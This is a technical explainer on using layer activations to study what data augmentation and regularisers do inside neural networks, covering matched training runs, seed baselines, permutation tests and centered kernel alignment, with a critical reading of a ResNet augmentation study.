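# Using Layer Activations to Trace the Effects of Data Augmentation and Regularisation

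## Layers, activations, augmentation and regularisation

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit in a layer outputs one of these numbers, called the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the network's weights, the coefficients that link the activations of one layer to those of the next, until the last layer gives the right answers on labelled examples. Engineers usually also add rotated or noisy copies of the examples, switch off parts of the network at random or penalise large weights, because these measures often improve accuracy on inputs from outside the training set. Accuracy shows only whether a measure helped, so researchers record and compare activations layer by layer to learn what it did inside the network.

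### From one image to a matrix

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained a small classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The first layer, a convolution, slides 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels across the image, and each filter produces a 28 by 28 map of how strongly it matches at each position. The network sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step then shrinks each map to 14 by 14 by keeping the largest value in each small block. A second convolution turns these into 64 maps, and more pooling shrinks them to 7 by 7. The resulting 3,136 numbers feed a layer of 128 units. Each unit's activation is a weighted sum of all 3,136 numbers, or zero if the sum is negative. The last layer converts the 128 activations into ten scores, one per digit, and the highest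 score is the answer.

When a handwritten 3 passes through the network, the layer of 128 units produces a row of 128 numbers, many of them probably zero. Each further image adds another row. Mutlu used 2,000 test images, 200 for each digit, which gives a table of 2,000 rows and 128 columns. In general, M inputs and N units give an M by N activation matrix $X$, in which the entry $x_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ for input $i$. Each row shows how the layer encodes one input, and each column shows how one unit responds across all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a layer's representation as this matrix.

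To compare networks, researchers feed each one the same fixed set of reference inputs, so that row 40 of every activation matrix corresponds to the same image. Column 40 of one matrix has no particular relation to column 40 of another, because renumbering the units of a hidden layer, and moving their weights with them, doesn't change the network's outputs. Most similarity measures therefore ignore the order of the columns, as Klabunde and colleagues note.

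Convolutional layers also require a choice of how to turn each image's activations into a single row. The second convolution in Mutlu's network outputs 64 maps of 14 by 14 for each image. Flattening them end to end gives 12,544 columns. Mutlu instead averaged each map, which gives 64 columns but discards where in the image each filter matched. Two studies of "the same layer" can therefore use rather different matrices.

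### Overfitting and the measures against it

A network overfits when it fits its training examples much better than it fits new ones from the same source. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, explain that a large network trained on few labelled examples overfits easily because many different settings of its weights reproduce the training labels almost perfectly, and nearly all of those settings do worse on new data.

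In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) show the effect clearly by replacing half of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Under ordinary training, the error on correctly labelled test images fell to a low of 18.8%, then rose to 44.6% by the end of the run. By then, the network's error on the training set was below 1% on both the random and the real labels. The random labels had no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorised them.

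Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the inputs. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) define it in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* through transformations that preserve the class, such as slightly rotating, shifting or blurring a "1". Which transformations qualify depends on the task, because a shoe turned upside down is still a shoe but a 6 becomes a 9.

It is tempting to think of augmentation simply as more data, but Dao and colleagues show that it does two separable things, at least in a simple case. They analyse a classifier that applies weights $w$ to fixed features $\phi(x)$ of the input. Write $\psi(x_i)$ for the average of the features over all altered copies $t$ of example $x_i$, and $\ell$ for the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. For small alterations, training on the copies is approximately the same as minimising

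$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,\ell\big(w^{\top}\psi(x_i);\,y_i\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell''\big(w^{\top}\psi(x_i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(w^{\top}\phi(t)\big)\right].$$

The averaged features in the left-hand term vary less when the input changes. The right-hand term penalises weights that give different outputs for different copies of one example, so augmentation also helps prevent overfitting. In a deep network, training also shapes the features, and the formula does not describe what happens to them, so this has to be measured.

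A regulariser is a change to training meant to reduce overfitting. Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced, switches off each hidden unit with probability one half every time a training example passes through the network, so that training cannot make a unit depend on particular others being present. After training, all the units are active, and their outgoing weights are halved because about twice as many units are active as during training.

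Weight decay adds a small penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, usually in proportion to the sum of their squares. For linear regression, dropout amounts on average to a form of the same penalty, as *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* (2024) recounts. Many modern networks, however, contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, so shrinking the weights that feed them does not change the output. In such networks, according to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), weight decay instead works by changing the effective learning rate, which is how far each training step moves the weights relative to their size.

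Label smoothing, as described in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), takes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct class drops from 1 to 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. Without smoothing, the target for the correct class is exactly 1, which finite scores can never reach, so training keeps pushing the correct score further above the rest.

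Mixup blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the network trains on

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If it comes out at 0.7, the result might be a picture that is 70% cat and 30% lorry, with a label to match. On the half-spoiled CIFAR-10 data, Zhang and colleagues got a final test error of 12.7% with strong mixup, and the network reproduced only about 14% of the random labels, not far above the 10% that guessing would give.

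Early stopping shortens training without otherwise changing the procedure. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it, one sets aside part of the training data as a validation set, stops training when the error on that set starts to rise, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest validation error. In the experiment with random labels, early stopping would have produced a network with an error near 18.8% instead of 44.6%.

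These categories overlap. Mixup alters inputs, as augmentation does, and softens labels, as label smoothing does. The term "regulariser" describes what a technique is meant to do, and a given technique may fail to do it. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) tested nine techniques on ten image and numerical datasets, with 15 training runs per network. Dropout gave a significant improvement on two datasets and weight decay on one. Quite often a technique made no detectable difference, and in some cases it did harm.

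### Invariance and equivariance

Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to horizontal strokes and another that responds to vertical ones. An image of a horizontal bar gives the activations (0.9, 0.1), and rotating the image by 90 degrees changes them to (0.1, 0.9). The layer is equivariant to this rotation because rotating any image by 90 degrees swaps the two activations. A unit in the next layer that adds them together is invariant to the rotation, since it outputs 1.0 for both images. The bar's orientation can be recovered from the pair of activations but not from their sum.

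In symbols, let $T$ be the transformation of the input and $f$ the map from an input to a layer's activations. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, use the standard definitions:

$$\text{invariance: } f(T(x))=f(x),\qquad \text{equivariance: } f(T(x))=T'(f(x)),$$

where $T'$ is a transformation of the activations that corresponds to $T$. If $T'$ changes nothing, equivariance turns into invariance, so invariance is the special case. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, ask for something more specific, namely that $T'$ be linear: multiplying the old activations by some matrix should give the new ones, at least approximately. Their reason is practical. If activations change after a rotation, the layer may have lost the spatial information or merely re-encoded it, and a test that only checks whether the activations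 stayed the same cannot tell these apart.

Real layers satisfy either equation only to a degree, and a layer can satisfy one much better than the other. In a seven-layer digit classifier, Bruintjes and colleagues found that the early and middle layers were much more equivariant than invariant to rotation. The network had learned rotated versions of the same feature in different channels (the separate maps of a convolutional layer).

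### Response to altered inputs and effect of altered training

People often confuse two questions about augmentation: how a trained network responds to altered inputs, and how training on altered inputs changed the network's response to unaltered ones. To distinguish them, it helps to write down the four activation matrices that a full experiment with rotation would produce for a single layer.

| | Upright images | Rotated images |
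|---|---|---|
| Network trained on upright images only | A | B |
| Network trained with rotated copies | C | D |

Comparing C with D shows how the augmented network responds to rotation, since the same network processes two versions of each image. Comparing A with C shows how augmented training changed the network's handling of ordinary images, since both networks receive the same version of each image.

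Suppose C and D are identical. Every rotated 3 then gets the same activations as its upright original, but training with rotations may still have moved the upright 3s and upright 8s apart, pushed them together or left them as they are in A. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, draw this distinction before measuring distances between networks on clean images only. They point out that it matters especially when the altered training images look unlike anything in the test set, as with heavy noise.

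The inference also fails in the other direction, because comparing A with C involves no rotated images. Two networks could match on every upright digit but differ on rotated ones, or differ on upright digits but be equally tolerant of rotation.

Comparing only C and D can also mislead, because a network may respond well to rotation for reasons unrelated to augmentation. Bruintjes and colleagues trained their seven-layer classifier on upright digits and again on digits rotated at random by multiples of 90 degrees, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of their rotational symmetries. They found no significant difference in rotation equivariance between the two networks up to the late part of the network. Someone who examined only the network trained on rotated digits would have credited the training data with equivariance that the other network also had. In a different network, trained on CIFAR-10,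 random cropping did increase equivariance to shifts in the middle and later layers. The table's row for the unaugmented network is needed to tell these two cases apart.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which final score is largest. For Mutlu's 2,000 reference images, it reduces 2,000 answers to one percentage, while the layer of 128 units alone produces 256,000 activations. Those activations can differ greatly without changing the percentage. He and colleagues note that many combinations of augmentation settings, such as strength and how often to apply it, can give nearly the same accuracy on held-out data.

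A network can solve a task while ignoring some of the information in its input, and different networks can ignore different things. A network that classifies digits only needs to keep the information that separates the ten classes. One network might discard the thickness of the pen and keep the slant of the writing, while another does the reverse, and both would read digits equally well. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formalises this by treating representational similarity as similarity on the most demanding task, reconstructing the input. Networks that match on that task also match on every simpler task derived from the input, but matching on a simpler task does not guarantee that they match on the others.

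Mutlu measured how much networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ internally. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then went through the same further training on all ten. In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. These 16 pairs still differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means that two layers arrange the images identically, and the networks in each pair gave different answers on about 3% of images. (Two networks that are each wrong 1.5% of the time can disagree that often if they fail on different images.) The experiment varied training order and used no augmentation, so it shows that equal accuracy can hide a lasting internal difference, but not how large a difference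 augmentation makes.

### What people conclude from activations

The most modest conclusion is that a layer changed, meaning that its activation matrix on the reference inputs differs between a network trained with a given augmentation or regulariser and one trained without it. This difference does not show whether the change was useful.

A stronger conclusion is that a layer became invariant. For instance, *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that training with augmentation forces networks with different random initial weights to converge to a similar invariant representation. A related but different conclusion is that a layer lost information, so that the angle of a digit or the colour of a background can no longer be recovered from its activations.

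Other conclusions are causal and use what happens in a layer to explain why the network performs well. Hinton and colleagues compared the first-layer features of two digit classifiers and found that they were simple and resembled pen strokes with dropout, but were hard to interpret without it. They took this as confirmation that dropout makes units less dependent on one another and so improves performance on new data. Explanations of robustness have the same form. Researchers find that the middle layers of a network trained on noisy images barely react to noise, and use this to explain why the network copes with it.

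## Setting up the training runs and recording activations

These conclusions require networks that differ only in the augmentation or regulariser under study. The researcher trains each network with several random seeds, varies the strength of the augmentation or regulariser in steps, feeds every network the same reference inputs, and records activations at chosen layers and points in training. A mistake at any stage can produce differences between activation matrices that neither the augmentation nor the regulariser caused.

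### Matched runs

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the examples, alter the images and pick the units that dropout switches off. A program generates all these numbers from a starting number called the random seed. In a matched design, each network trained with the augmentation is paired with one trained without it, and both have the same architecture, initial weights, order of examples and learning-rate schedule. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* uses this design to compare procedures, including dropout, for training a network that predicts behaviour. It trains the network ten times with each procedure, and each run has the same initial weights and order of examples as its counterparts under the other procedures.

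Giving two runs the same seed does not guarantee that they will match, because a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses but not the program's result (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026). If random rotation and shuffling draw from the same generator, the augmented network receives its examples in a different order from its partner. Using separate generators prevents this. Graphics processors can also introduce tiny differences between repeats of the same computation. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) checked their set-up with an easy test to copy: they trained two copies of a network without any change and confirmed that the results were identical.

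Varying the strength of an augmentation in steps helps to identify its effects, because a change that grows with the strength is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference. In one study, He and colleagues trained networks at four strengths of each of eight augmentations, such as rotations of up to 4, 12, 18 and 24 degrees, and kept the architecture, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs (passes through the training set) the same.

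### How far identically configured networks diverge

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights. All ten reached an accuracy between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each layer, the researchers measured the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images, which gives 499,500 distances per network. They then squared the correlation between two networks' distances to get the share of variance the networks have in common. This shared variance was high in the first layer but fell to an average of 44% across all 45 pairs of networks in the last layer. It fell to 71% for a seven-layer network, and to 62% in the least consistent layer of AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

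Most of the disagreement between networks lay within classes. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average position of each class, the last layers of the nine-layer networks shared 88% of their variance. The networks arranged the ten classes similarly but differed in where they placed individual images within each class. A measurement on class averages should therefore vary less between seeds than one on single images.

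Dropout reduced the divergence. The same researchers trained ten networks at each of nine dropout probabilities from 0 to 0.8. The shared variance in the last layer rose to 64.7% at a probability of 0.6 before falling again, a peak they would have missed by comparing only 0 with 0.8. They attribute the rise to dropout gathering the images of a class more tightly around the class average, on which the networks mostly agree anyway. At 0.8 the averages agreed less, with a shared variance of 74% instead of 88%.

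Kwok and colleagues tested how small a difference between two networks can lead them to different solutions. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same random alterations. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to make the copies settle into different solutions, since networks with weights part-way between theirs had a much higher training loss than either copy. The same small changes had far less effect after 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 updates. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights still mattered. Earlier and larger changes also left the copies' activations less alike in the last block of layers.

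An augmentation changes the first examples a network receives, when training is most sensitive, so matched partners will probably drift apart even if the network learns nothing from the augmentation. The researcher should therefore compare their difference with a seed baseline, which is how much the same measurement differs between networks trained identically except for the random seed. For matched partners, a closer control is a pair of unaugmented networks that share their initial weights and differ only in the order of examples, because they drift apart in the same way without the augmentation.

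The baseline needs more than one pair of networks trained without augmentation. Iceland and Kanan (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations*, trained twelve networks per architecture, one for each of ten augmentations or combinations and two without augmentation, and used the similarity between those last two as the baseline. In their 32-layer network, flips and crops together lowered the average similarity to the unaugmented networks by 1.83% relative to this baseline, while blanking out a square of each image raised it by 1.12%. A single pair can't show whether shifts of this size exceed the ordinary variation between seeds.

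The spread between seeds also needs to be measured in both conditions, since a regulariser can change it, as dropout did for Mehrer and colleagues. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, weight decay made networks more sensitive to small early changes. The spread also depends on what is measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified robustness (how often one can prove that small alterations to an input won't change the answer), and contrasts this with an earlier finding of 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds. Stable accuracy is therefore not evidence that a measurement on activations is stable.

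### Choosing the reference inputs

Activations are usually recorded on test images. By the end of training, a network trained without augmentation has processed each training image many times in the same form, while one trained with augmentation has processed mostly altered copies. Activations on training images therefore mix general features with traces of particular images, which is useful only for studying memorisation.

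Comparing how two networks process ordinary images requires clean inputs, and measuring invariance also requires altered versions. In either case, the researcher should prepare the images once and save them. A common mistake is to reuse the training data loader, which shuffles and alters images at random. The same row then corresponds to a different image in each activation matrix, so even two identical networks appear to differ.

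The number of images matters in relation to the number of units. With few inputs and many units, some similarity scores come out high for any two matrices. The standard form of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, has this flaw. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated matrices of random numbers. When both have N inputs and P units, it reduces to

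$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the formula gives about 0.5. The second convolution in Mutlu's digit classifier has 12,544 columns when flattened and 64 when averaged over positions. For unrelated matrices with 2,000 images, the formula gives 0.86 at the flattened size and 0.03 at the averaged size. Real activations are correlated across units, so the inflation will not match the formula exactly.

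A debiased version of CKA largely removes the problem. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to language models' representations raised the standard score but not the debiased one. The usual correction deals only with limited inputs. Recording only a sample of a layer's units to save storage introduces a separate bias, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives a further correction for it. Researchers can check any similarity score by shuffling the rows of one matrix and computing the score again, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić do in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The new score is what unrelated matrices would get.

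### Recording the activations

Before recording activations, the researcher normally switches the network to evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, so units are no longer set to zero at random. It also changes batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and spread, to use running averages from training instead of values computed from the current batch. In training mode, an image's activations would depend on which other images were in its batch. If a network was trained with augmentation, its running averages come from altered images, so this rescaling may account for part of the difference between its activations on clean images and those of a network trained without augmentation.

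Leaving dropout on while recording can be a deliberate choice. Mehrer and colleagues recorded each network ten times with dropout active, switched off the same units in every network each time, and averaged the distances. At a dropout probability of 0.6, this raised the shared variance from 64.7% to 67.8%. Comparing a network recorded with dropout active to one recorded without it would mix the effect of that setting with the effect of training.

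Activations must also be recorded at the same point within a layer throughout, for example always after the step that sets negative values to zero. The maps of a convolutional layer must be either always flattened or always averaged. He and colleagues flattened them and, where this gave more than 1,000 columns, kept only the 1,000 directions along which the activations varied most. These directions retained at least 75% of the variance, but a small effect of augmentation could lie in the discarded part.

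Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, divide an input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and produce a row of activations for each token. Gröger and colleagues averaged these rows over all tokens for language models, but for image models they used only the class token, an extra token whose activations represent the whole image. An average over tokens should leave out the padding added to bring short texts up to a common length, or the result will partly depend on text length.

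### Equal epochs or equal training loss

Networks trained with augmentation often fit their training data more slowly, so after the same number of epochs they may be at an earlier stage of learning. Representations also change during training. In the experiment by Mehrer and colleagues, networks with different initial weights were most alike after the first epoch, then grew apart, and only settled from about epoch 50 of 350. A difference in activations at a fixed epoch could therefore come from the augmentation or from slower progress.

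He and colleagues fixed the number of epochs for each architecture. Kwok and colleagues chose the training length for each configuration so that the average training loss ended below 0.15, which took between 10,000 and 25,000 updates. Iceland and Kanan trained for 200 epochs and then used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so their networks could come from different epochs. Researchers can compare networks at equal epochs to see what augmentation does for a given amount of training, or at equal loss to see what it does at a given level of fit.

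A researcher who saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at intervals during training) can make both comparisons without retraining. Mutlu reports both for the networks that learned digits in opposite orders. After 10,000 updates of shared training, the average difference over all 20 pairs was 0.153, close to the 0.139 for the pairs matched on accuracy.

To match the networks on loss, both must be evaluated separately on clean training images with ordinary labels. The losses logged during training are not comparable, because the augmented and regularised network's loss is computed on altered images, with dropout active and perhaps with smoothed labels.

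It also helps to check for runs that went wrong. Iceland and Kanan found the largest average effect for mixup in an 18-layer network, where similarity fell by 16.9%. That network reached only 49.8% accuracy, compared with 70% to 73% for the nine other augmented versions, so the drop in similarity may reflect poor training more than anything particular to mixup.

### How many runs

Suppose a researcher has three plain and three augmented networks, each trained with its own seed, and one measurement from each, such as an invariance score for a particular layer. If augmentation had no effect, the labels "plain" and "augmented" would be interchangeable among the six networks. A permutation test compares the two groups under every possible assignment of the labels. The p-value is the share of assignments in which the augmented group leads by at least as much as it did under the real labels. There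 are 20 ways to choose three networks out of six, and the real assignment is one of them, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05, however strong the effect. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule that the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of rearrangements.

With five networks per condition, there are 252 ways to assign the networks to the two conditions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is low enough for testing one layer at a threshold of 0.05, but a researcher who tests twenty layers at that threshold should expect one false positive on average if augmentation has no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, lower than any p-value that five runs per condition can produce.

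These counts assume that every network has its own seed. Matched networks start from the same weights and may resemble each other because of it, so the test can swap labels only within a pair, which leaves far fewer possible assignments.

| Runs per condition | Assignments, separate seeds | Smallest p-value | Assignments, matched pairs | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 8 | 0.125 |
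| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 64 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 48,620 | 0.00002 | 512 | 0.0020 |

All of these values are for a one-sided test, where the direction of the change is chosen in advance. A two-sided test doubles them. Matching helps when the matched runs share much of their random variation, because comparing them cancels it. If matched runs diverge as quickly as the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest, separate seeds may be a better use of a few runs.

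### Testing many layers at once

A permutation test on the largest difference across layers removes the need for the Bonferroni threshold. For each of the twenty layers, the researcher divides the difference between the group averages by its standard error, then keeps the largest of the twenty results. The researcher then reassigns the group labels of whole networks, so that all twenty layers of a network move together, and again keeps the largest result. Doing this for all 252 assignments shows how large the biggest of twenty differences tends to be when group membership has no effect. A layer counts as changed if at most 12 of the 252 maxima equal or exceed its original result, since 12/252 is just under 0.05.

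The smallest possible p-value is still 1/252, but it now only has to be below 0.05, because the maxima already correct for testing twenty layers. Four networks per condition with separate seeds can be enough, as can five matched pairs if the test is one-sided. The method also accounts for the tendency of neighbouring layers to change together, which the Bonferroni correction does not. Dividing by the standard error puts the layers on a common scale. Otherwise, the layer with the noisiest values would supply nearly every maximum and hide a change elsewhere.

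Brain researchers developed this approach for scans, where they run a separate test at every point of the image, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a standard introduction. Gröger and colleagues apply the same idea to network layers, but they shuffle the images instead of the labels of the runs. Their test shows whether two networks represent the images in related ways at all, and two networks trained on the same task almost certainly do. It can't show whether augmentation caused a difference, and using 10,000 images instead of 1,000 doesn't make up for training too few networks.

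Similarity scores need similar care because each one compares two networks. Ten networks give 45 pairs but only ten independent runs, so the researcher should shuffle the condition labels of the networks and then recompute the scores. With ten networks in each of two conditions, there are 184,756 possible assignments, and a random sample of them is enough. The count must include the real assignment, because leaving it out can produce a p-value of exactly zero. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software packages make this mistake.

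Being able to reach a small p-value does not mean that an experiment is likely to do so. For matched pairs, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate $s$, the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, and a decision about $\Delta$, the smallest average difference worth detecting. The usual approximation for an 80% chance of detecting it in a single layer, with a two-sided threshold of 0.05, is

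$$n\approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

This gives 8 pairs if the smallest difference of interest equals the standard deviation, and 32 if it is half the standard deviation. A search through many layers needs more pairs.

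## Finding which layers changed with centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can score how similar the activations of two networks are at each layer, where one network was trained with data augmentation and the other without. The augmentation may have had the most effect on the layers with the lowest scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed using CKA to compare networks, and CKA is now probably the most popular measure for this.

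### From activations to a score

Because units do not correspond across networks, CKA compares relations between images. It first centres each activation matrix by subtracting each column's average. Then, for every pair of images, it multiplies their rows unit by unit and adds up the results. This dot product is large and positive if both images shift the units from their averages in the same direction, and negative if they shift them in opposite directions. For M images, the dot products form an M by M table, $XX^\top$, called the Gram matrix. The other network's table, $YY^\top$, is the same size even if its layer has a different number of units.

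To compare the two tables, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of each table:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The right-hand form gives the same number from dot products between units, which takes less computation when a layer has fewer units than there are images. This version is called linear CKA. Others replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity between images, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

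For example, three networks with two units each could process four images of digits. The first unit responds to 3s and the second to upright writing.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright 3 | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Slanted 3 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Upright 8 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Slanted 8 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In network A, the units average 2 and 1, so centring turns the four rows into (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The dot products of the upright 3 with all four images, including itself, are 5, 3, −3 and −5. In network B they are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 10 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 20. The other three rows of each table hold the same numbers in a different order and also give 20, for a total of 80. The squared entries sum to 272 for A and 32 for B, so the score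 is $80/\sqrt{272\times 32}$, or 0.86. The same calculation for A and C gives 0.97.

Network C scores closer to A than network B does, even though B keeps both distinctions, with one at half strength, and C no longer separates upright writing from slanted.

### What the score ignores

Swapping the two units of network A leaves every dot product unchanged, so the swapped network scores 1 against the original. So does any rotation or reflection of the activations. (The rotation is of the space in which each unit is an axis, not of the images.) Doubling all the activations multiplies every dot product by four, but the division cancels this. CKA would therefore not detect a regulariser that only shrank all of a layer's activations by the same factor.

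Changing the strength of one unit relative to another alters the score, as network B shows, even though the next layer can compensate by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues kept this sensitivity for two reasons. They prove that a measure which ignores every reversible linear change gives the same score to any two representations with at least as many units as inputs, provided the activations are not redundant. Convolutional layers are often that wide. They also point out that the relative strength of different directions affects how a network learns, so a comparison should account for it.

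To test CKA, "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different initial weights and matched each layer to the most similar layer in another copy. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several methods based on canonical correlation. This is good evidence that CKA can match layers across seeds, but weaker evidence that it can detect the effect of an augmentation, which may be much smaller than the difference between adjacent layers.

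### Ten augmentations in four ResNets

Iceland and Kanan used CKA to find which layers augmentation changes in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. The researchers trained ResNet-32 and ResNet-56, which have fewer than a million weights each, from scratch on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have about 11 and 23 million weights, they started from weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes.

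Eight of their ten augmentations alter one image at a time. Solarising inverts the bright pixels, cutout covers a square with grey, and AutoAugment applies pairs of alterations from a ready-made list. The other two, mixup and cutmix, combine images. Cutmix does this by pasting a rectangle from one image into another.

For each convolutional layer, the researchers compared the augmented network $a$ with both unaugmented networks, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and expressed the result as a percentage fall from the similarity between those two:

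$$\text{impact}=\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(n_1,n_2)-\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{CKA}(n_1,a)+\mathrm{CKA}(n_2,a)\right]}{\mathrm{CKA}(n_1,n_2)}.$$

If two unaugmented networks score 0.90 with each other, and 0.80 and 0.82 with the augmented one, the last two scores average 0.81. The impact is then (0.90 − 0.81)/0.90, or 10%. A negative impact means the augmented network resembles the unaugmented ones more than they resemble each other. The table gives the impact averaged over all convolutional layers, with test accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

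| Augmentation | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 1.17 (88.83) | 8.13 (88.63) | 4.32 (71.01) | 3.39 (77.01) |
| Brightness | 6.37 (82.37) | 5.74 (83.20) | 1.15 (71.24) | 1.02 (77.47) |
| Crop | 2.93 (90.64) | 3.89 (89.51) | 3.89 (72.62) | 3.46 (78.73) |
| Cutout | −1.12 (87.84) | 2.26 (87.76) | 0.14 (71.68) | 0.04 (77.64) |
| Flip | −0.12 (87.39) | 1.25 (85.94) | 0.26 (72.90) | −0.12 (78.38) |
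| Flip and crop | 1.83 (92.02) | 2.94 (91.01) | 4.56 (73.18) | 3.05 (79.22) |
| Hue | 0.28 (84.97) | 3.93 (80.58) | 2.40 (70.13) | 1.84 (76.48) |
| Solarise | −0.01 (83.83) | 7.02 (83.80) | 1.51 (70.53) | 1.57 (76.87) |
| Mixup | 7.26 (88.19) | 3.28 (80.78) | 16.91 (49.75) | −0.14 (77.40) |
| Cutmix | 4.92 (88.38) | 15.63 (88.52) | 2.11 (71.27) | 5.75 (77.97) |

(The original prints the last value as "5.75-". The accompanying text treats cutmix as having a substantial effect on ResNet-50, so the stray sign is probably a misprint.)

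Iceland and Kanan found that augmentation mostly changed the deeper layers of fine-tuned networks, but changed early and deep layers alike in networks trained from scratch. Augmentations that combine two images had considerably more impact than those that alter one. How a network responded also depended on its number of layers. They found no strong link between impact and accuracy. For example, flips gave ResNet-50 its third-best accuracy but hardly changed its CKA.

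### Do the numbers support the conclusions?

A two-image augmentation has the largest impact in all four columns. A random ranking would produce this about once in 625 times, which gives the conclusion some support, although the researchers may have chosen the grouping after seeing the results. But mixup and cutmix alternate in first place, and the other one comes third, seventh, sixth and last. In ResNet-56, AutoAugment, solarising and brightness changes, which all work on single images, had more impact than mixup. In ResNet-50, mixup left the average similarity slightly above the baseline.

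The largest value in the table is for the ResNet-18 network with mixup, which trained poorly. Excluding that network, mixup's average impact is 3.5%, below AutoAugment's 4.3% across all four networks. Mixup and cutmix also blend the labels, so even a reliable difference would not show that combining the images caused it.

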